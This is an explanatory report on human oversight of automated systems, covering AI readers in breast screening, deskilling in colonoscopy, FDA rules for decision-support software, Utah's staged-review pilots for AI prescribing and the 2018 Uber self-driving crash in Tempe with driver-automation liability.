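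A screening programme can keep radiologists' readings independent of the AI by using the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found anything. This performed better than conventional reading, but two radiologists still have to read every examination, so it is less attractive to a programme short of radiologists.

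### Detection skills after doctors get used to AI

Doctors who rely on AI may gradually become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma when working without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

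A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was not randomised. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. The fall remained after adjusting for measured differences, but unmeasured ones could still have contributed to it. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, then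 fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI differed significantly before and after the period of AI use.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian study may also have missed a small effect, particularly among inexperienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

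Loss of skill could also have biased MASAI's results. Its radiologists switched between reading with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. If using AI made them less attentive when reading without it, they would have read the control group's mammograms less accurately than usual, and the AI's advantage would look too large. There is no direct evidence that this happened. In routine use, radiologists would rarely read without AI, but a programme would still depend on them to do so when the software fails.

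### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not legally binding. In the version that the FDA (2026) reissued on 29 January, software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

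- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

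Software that analyses mammograms fails the first condition, even if a radiologist can easily check the areas it marks. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity. Because the condition concerns the software's input data, two tools that give the same advice can be regulated differently. If a tool uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a diagnostic recommendation that the radiologist then revises and finalises, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. If the tool also analyses the image to produce those findings, the rules apply.

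Advisory software that doesn't analyze images can still fail the fourth condition. The FDA gives the example of a tool that uses a woman's medical record and latest mammography report to list options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases. Clinicians have plenty of time to consider its advice, but it is still a device because they can't find out exactly which information it uses, whether its test data resembled their own patients, or which factors mattered most in a particular recommendation. Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that time pressure makes automation bias worse.

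The fourth condition requires only that clinicians be able to check the advice. In the Dratsch experiment, the radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them and still accepted many wrong suggestions. The UK regulator's test for hiring, by contrast, depends on whether the reviewer actually assesses the result. The American approach makes sense for a rule about products, since a developer can control what its software shows but not how carefully a hospital's doctors read it. But a product can be exempt even if the clinicians overseeing it rarely notice errors they could catch.

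Regulating the software as a device doesn't settle who is liable for a missed cancer. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, giving a reason other than the advice itself. A radiologist who clears thousands of women a year could do this for disagreements with the AI, but probably not for every low score.

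## AI prescriptions in Utah under loosening review

In breast screening, a radiologist still makes the decision about every woman, however much the AI influences it. In Utah, the company Nolla Health began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review, in which doctors approve the first prescriptions one by one, then review later ones only after they are issued, and finally check a sample.

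| Patients | What a physician does | If the physician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription | The patient gets no prescription |
| 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | The patient already has the prescription |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | The patient already has the prescription |

The AI is advisory for the first 100 patients. From patient 101 it acts without approval, and the physician only reviews its decisions afterwards. The model, its questions and its list of drugs can all stay the same after this step. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call the step the delegation boundary, because the system may now act without a clinician authorising the particular case.

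Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, describes stricter conditions for pilots of this kind in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only if physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI missed no "hard stop" (a condition that should block a prescription) across hundreds of cases. Physicians then review decisions weekly, and in the last stage they audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The requirement of hundreds of cases doesn't quite fit a first stage of 100 patients, but the performance conditions matter more than the exact count, since a company could reach any number of patients with a poor record.

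Other limits stay in place throughout. The AI may prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. If a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, the AI must block them or refer them to a physician. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time.

### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers only renewals of prescriptions a clinician has already written. It has run since January 2026, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't change a dose or renew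 a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. Physicians were to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review those for the next 1,000 after the fact, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The Office has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in early November 2026. The country's first pilot for autonomous renewals was therefore still an advisory system ten months after it started.

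The pharmacist becomes more important once physicians review renewals only afterwards. Doctronic must label its AI renewals, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer a renewal to a company physician. A pharmacist who does this before handing over the drug has real-time control, but may know little about what the patient told the AI.

The Office says it supervises pilots like Nolla's more closely because it considers new prescriptions riskier than renewals. The risk also depends on the drug. Nolla's AI can prescribe only skin treatments, while the about 190 drugs that Doctronic's AI can renew include blood thinners such as apixaban. A physician who finds a mistaken acne prescription a week later can usually just tell the patient to stop using it, but a week may be too long to catch a mistake with a blood thinner.

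### Waived rules and liability

Utah normally requires a licence to prescribe. Doctronic's agreement does not change that law, but the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce it against the renewals the agreement covers. The Division also relaxes some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The Division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal and relying on the AI, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient.

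The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's relief to the services in its own proposal and to twelve months from launch. Other laws still apply in both pilots, including the federal rules on medical software.

Patients can still sue for malpractice at every stage. Each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, and Nolla must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. Its terms of service must not exclude its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

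In the first stage, the approving physician is in much the same position as any doctor signing a prescription. From the second stage on, the named physician may not have seen the prescription before the patient collects the drug. The same parties are still formally answerable, but a patient would probably find it easier to show that the company designed or monitored the system badly than that the physician was careless. The Office says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Division's promise not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers.

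Companies with pilots like Nolla's must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports, covering complaints, referrals to physicians and how often physicians agreed with the AI. They must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Any of these immediately pauses autonomous prescribing, and physicians go back to approving every prescription, which makes the AI advisory again. The state can also end a pilot at any time, for any reason.

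Doctronic must report agreement rates separately for the renewals its AI granted and those it refused. The separate rate for refusals is useful because reviewing only granted renewals would miss patients whom the AI wrongly turned away.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose physicians find no harmful error in the AI's first *n* prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

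(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Prescriptions with no harmful error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this record if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

An AI that makes a harmful error for one patient in 100 has a better than one-in-three chance of completing the first stage without making any. Completing 500 patients without a harmful error would be much stronger evidence, but it still couldn't rule out an error rate of 0.6%, which would mean 60 harmful prescriptions among 10,000 patients. The actual rate could be far lower.

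These figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble those that come later. If the AI is worse at recognising acne on dark skin, and only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, five correct prescriptions would still leave an upper bound of about 45% on the error rate for that group. Doctronic's original threshold had a similar problem, because 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs might include little more than one renewal per drug. Counting 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs is a clear improvement, although a rarely used drug can still move to looser review with its group on very little evidence.

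The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the bounds double, to about 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. Physicians rely on information the AI collected, so they may not notice if it failed to ask about something. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate that the company must reach to advance, unless physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

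Physicians may also have a legal reason to agree with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A physician who wrongly rejects an AI's advice may therefore look worse than one who makes the same mistake without any advice.

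Finally, the model must stay the same. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and use clinical outcomes in its training, which may well make it better on average. But a clean record from before an update is weaker evidence about the updated system. Before releasing a new version, the company could run it on the cases physicians have already reviewed, and return to prior approval if the results differ much.

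### What a sample can catch

In the last stage, physicians see only some of the prescriptions. If 1% are wrong and a physician checks 20 chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the physician would have to check about 300 prescriptions, which would take 15 weeks at 20 a week. If the physician recognises only half the errors, the chance of noticing one in a given week drops below 10%. Small samples are much better at detecting a sudden breakdown. If a faulty update made 20% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 99% of the time.

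The audit sample should grow with the number of prescriptions the AI writes. Reviewing 20 a week covers 20% of them if the AI writes 100, but only 1% if it writes 2,000. The Office's 10% minimum keeps the share from falling that low. If ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a random 10% audit has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

On average, though, that audit includes only one of the ten. In the error model, the share of errors that the human corrects (*c*) therefore can't exceed about 10% even with perfect reviewers, and some corrections will come too late to help the patient. Sampling is mainly a delayed control, and many of the errors outside the sample have to be found through patients' complaints and reports of side effects.

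### Access, cost and the medical board's objections

The benefits to patients could be large. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care physicians. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Nolla Health advertised its acne app at $59 a month in September 2025, but the two prices may not cover the same care.

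Delay can also harm patients. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication as prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Easier renewals could address only part of that problem, but a fair comparison has to include patients who run out of a drug while waiting for a doctor, as well as those for whom the AI makes a mistake.

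On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinical reassessment. As an example of the risk, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that a patient's latest blood test might call for a different dose. Doctronic's AI asks whether patients have completed the appropriate tests, but its information is limited to the records and answers it receives.

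The state refused the next day. Its main reason, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about the AI renewing drugs on its own, which only the later phases allow. The state also cited the medical questions the AI asks, the AI's automatic referral of complex cases, and the state's power to cancel the pilot.

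Early results are mildly reassuring. According to Hooper Lundy, reviewers rated the reported incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. Bruce's *AMA* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association does not rule out clinical AI that acts with some autonomy, but holds that evidence must justify its authority. Staged review is a sensible way to gather that evidence. The case for moving beyond the first stage is stronger for Nolla's acne treatments than for Doctronic's full list, because mistakes with acne treatments are usually less serious and easier to undo.

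### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

On 24 November 2026 the Office published a draft law that would treat the stages of these pilots differently. According to Nonalgorithmic, review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, and had the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician objects would not count. The draft also excludes review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information. It therefore combines Baum and Laux's causal test with a test of the review's quality. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot could pass, and the later stages could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state.

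The draft would also divide liability along the same line. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if the system had given no reasonable sign of the error, though the patient could challenge that presumption. If the system acted before any clinician reviewed its output, everyone who controlled it, including the developer, would be liable for malpractice as a health care provider, and the patient could recover the full amount from any of them. In Nolla's pilot, more of the liability would fall on the company from patient 101, when its AI starts to prescribe without approval. That seems fairer than relying on the name of a physician who may never have seen the prescription.

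## The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only two seconds to act, while physicians reviewing Utah's AI prescriptions can often correct a mistake days later. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a paid operator (often called a safety driver), sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was a supervised system because it kept driving if she did nothing.

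The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video of Vasquez.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

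| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
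| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second pause before any emergency braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she was travelling along the lane she was in, as a car or bicycle normally would.

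Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision, not just make it less severe. Removing the pause alone would not have saved Herzberg, because when it began, avoiding her already required harder braking than Uber's settings allowed.

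Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

Accounts differ on what she was looking at. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at the time. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said in 2023 that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In every version she was looking away from the road, though reading work messages would be easier to excuse than watching television.

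### How much time an attentive operator had

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a bend, where even careful drivers tend to look along their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her, and from there Vasquez would have had a clear view of Herzberg entering the next lane. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding, depending on whether one counts from the straight or from first detection.

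The lower figure is probably too cautious. It is roughly the 3.9 seconds remaining minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that keeps its speed. The stopping distance is

*v*²/2*a*,

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 44 mph and the 0.92 g that police measured on that road, this is about 70 feet. The operator could therefore have let the car travel another 173 feet before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds.

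Vasquez braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. This suggests that she would have stopped in time if she had been watching when the car reached the straight and had reacted as quickly. But when she looked up, Herzberg was directly ahead and the danger was obvious. A few seconds earlier, it would have been less clear that anyone needed to act.

This uncertainty is worse for a supervisor than for a driver. A driver brakes when someone steps into the road, but a supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator who gave the car one second to respond would have used more than a third of the 2.7 seconds.

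The Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The vision specialist Marc Green objects on his website, Visual Expert, that the police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. His objection is fair and gives reason to doubt that operators will keep watching the road, but it doesn't overturn the finding that an operator who was watching would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

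### Why watching is hard

During the Second World War, the British military wanted to know how long radar operators could keep looking for faint, infrequent signals. Norman Mackworth reported his experiments on this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. They had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline in performance the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that it largely disappeared when people alternated between watching and resting every half-hour.

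Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, long enough for such a decline to set in. In that time the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds, whereas Mackworth's participants had a double jump to report every two or three minutes on average. The clock experiments explain only part of the crash, though, because Vasquez missed a person in the road while looking elsewhere, and the participants missed small movements on a dial they were watching.

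The NTSB explains this with *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the final trip, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg 23 minutes later. Nothing had happened the first time, so she had learned during the trip itself to treat looking away as safe.

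Other operators had similar lapses. Wired describes how Adam Caplinger, an Uber operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Video showed that he had also kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. Uber also fired the operator who had designed its poster against phone use, for photographing a plane's trail. In 2013, Google asked employees to supervise self-driving cars on their commutes. Some typed on their phones or fell asleep, and Google stopped the experiment within weeks.

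Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to make sure the automation works. They also leave that person the situations they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The person gets less practice at the task and understands less of what is happening when something fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

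Ironically, improvements to Uber's software made its operators less attentive. Staff told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. Loss of skill was not the problem in Tempe, since braking for a pedestrian takes no special skill.

### How long drivers need to take over

A car could in principle let its driver look away and sound an alert when it needs help. Whether this works depends on how long the driver needs to respond. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and were quicker in urgent situations.

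An average hides the slow responses, which matter most for safety. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Driving well again can take longer than resuming control. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

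Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, so they should have reacted faster than most people in these studies. But the alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, so Vasquez could exercise real-time control only by noticing the danger herself.

### The safeguards Uber removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one operator, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB found that this change increased the demands on the operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to pay attention. Other companies, such as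 GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division urged executives to put the second operator back, Wired reports.

Uber also filmed every operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually doing so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and fired nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. If she had behaved on earlier trips as she did on the last one, ten randomly chosen moments from a single trip would on average have shown her looking down three or four times. Uber gave her a performance award in late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

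The third safeguard, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, did not depend on human attention. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may be optimistic, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

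In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The car would have covered its stopping distance in about 1.1 seconds at its initial speed, so a distracted operator would have had about 1.4 seconds to react, less than Vasquez took after looking up. The automatic braking would have been much more useful than the warning because it required no reaction from the operator.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes so that Volvo's system could stay on. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber could have taken at least some of these precautions earlier, since putting a second person in the car required no new technology.

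### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calls the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture.

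Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the agency contradicted its own analysis by concluding that people are very poor at monitoring automation, then naming one person's poor monitoring as the main cause. This criticism is a little too strong, because a lapse can be predictable across many operators and still avoidable by the one who commits it. But because the agency's purpose is to prevent future crashes, it might reasonably have put the predictability of such lapses first, since Uber could change its procedures more easily than it could change human attention.

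Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the criminal case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear how she weighed Uber's decisions to use one operator and switch off Volvo's braking. She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

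In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, for which she faced four to eight years in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash had been a matter of time with no second employee in the car.

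### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator serves as a *moral crumple zone* by taking the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised operators' mistakes even though confusing equipment or automation had contributed to them.

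The distribution of blame in Tempe fits the idea well. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, though she had not written the software, disabled Volvo's brakes or decided that operators should work alone. A month after prosecutors cleared Uber, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving unit, according to Wired.

Her lack of control is harder to establish. She could take over at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, and she could see the road clearly. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on people crossing away from crosswalks, and had forbidden her to use a phone while driving. It paid its operators about $20 to $24 an hour mainly to watch the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. But the job did not require an operator who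 was already watching to respond instantly, and Vasquez had looked away 23 times in the last three minutes. Some of her former colleagues, including the one Uber had fired over a photo, thought her conduct was far worse than an ordinary lapse.

Elish's term would fit better if Vasquez had been watching the road and the car had swerved without warning. She had enough control to deserve some of the blame, but not all of it. A more attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash. However, Uber had hundreds of operators working alone for hours, and even its infrequent checks had shown that some of them used their phones. Sooner or later one of them was likely to look away at the wrong moment, and only Uber could reduce that risk across the fleet.

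Besides paying the settlements, Uber lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its operation there. But these consequences fell on the company as a whole, and some of its employees told Wired they were surprised that no leader had lost their job over the crash. Vasquez was a test operator working under Uber's rules, so her conviction is a poor guide to liability for cars sold to the public.

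## Liability for supervised and self-driving cars

Uber trained Vasquez for three weeks and paid her to watch the road. A private owner who uses a driver-assistance feature gets no such training and may have bought the feature to make driving less tiring. How closely the owner has to watch depends on how much of the driving the feature does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and most arguments about liability concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

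### The driver's duty at Levels 2, 3 and 4

| Level | Who watches the road | What the human must do | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human | Supervise continuously and intervene without waiting for an alert | The car keeps driving, possibly into a hazard it has not recognised |
| 3 | The car | Stay ready, and take over when the car requests it | The car drives until it reaches its limits, and may then stop where it is |
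| 4 | The car, within set conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold | The car copes by itself |

A Level 2 car is a supervised system. It steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must take over all the driving immediately when necessary, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 3 the car does all the driving, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over. Level 3 doesn't fit neatly into either basic form of partial oversight, because the car acts by default and nobody monitors it until it requests a takeover. A Level 4 car must handle the driving even if a human doesn't respond properly, according to the older wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*.

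An early SAE summary, *automated driving*, defines a request to intervene as a notice that the human should "promptly" begin or resume driving. In the simulator study described earlier, people took up to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. A car travelling at 60 mph covers more than 2,200 feet in that time, so to give the slowest of them enough time, a Level 3 car has to detect a situation it can't handle nearly half a mile ahead. The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to notice such situations without a request from the car.

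A car's automation level depends on both how well the software drives and what role the maker designs for the human. A maker whose software could handle almost every trip can still sell it as Level 2, and the driver remains responsible for the rare trip it can't handle.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system that kept the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

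McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. Tesla argued that he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest.

The jury put compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million went to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

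Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July and lists the case as pending.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would cut the jury's $200 million punitive award to about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of compensatory damages, but would leave it unchanged if the court counted the full $129 million, since the award is only about 1.6 times that amount.

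Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved rather than on its share of responsibility for the harm, and a company can behave badly and still be the smaller cause of a crash. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, therefore matters more.

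### Whether a warning is enough

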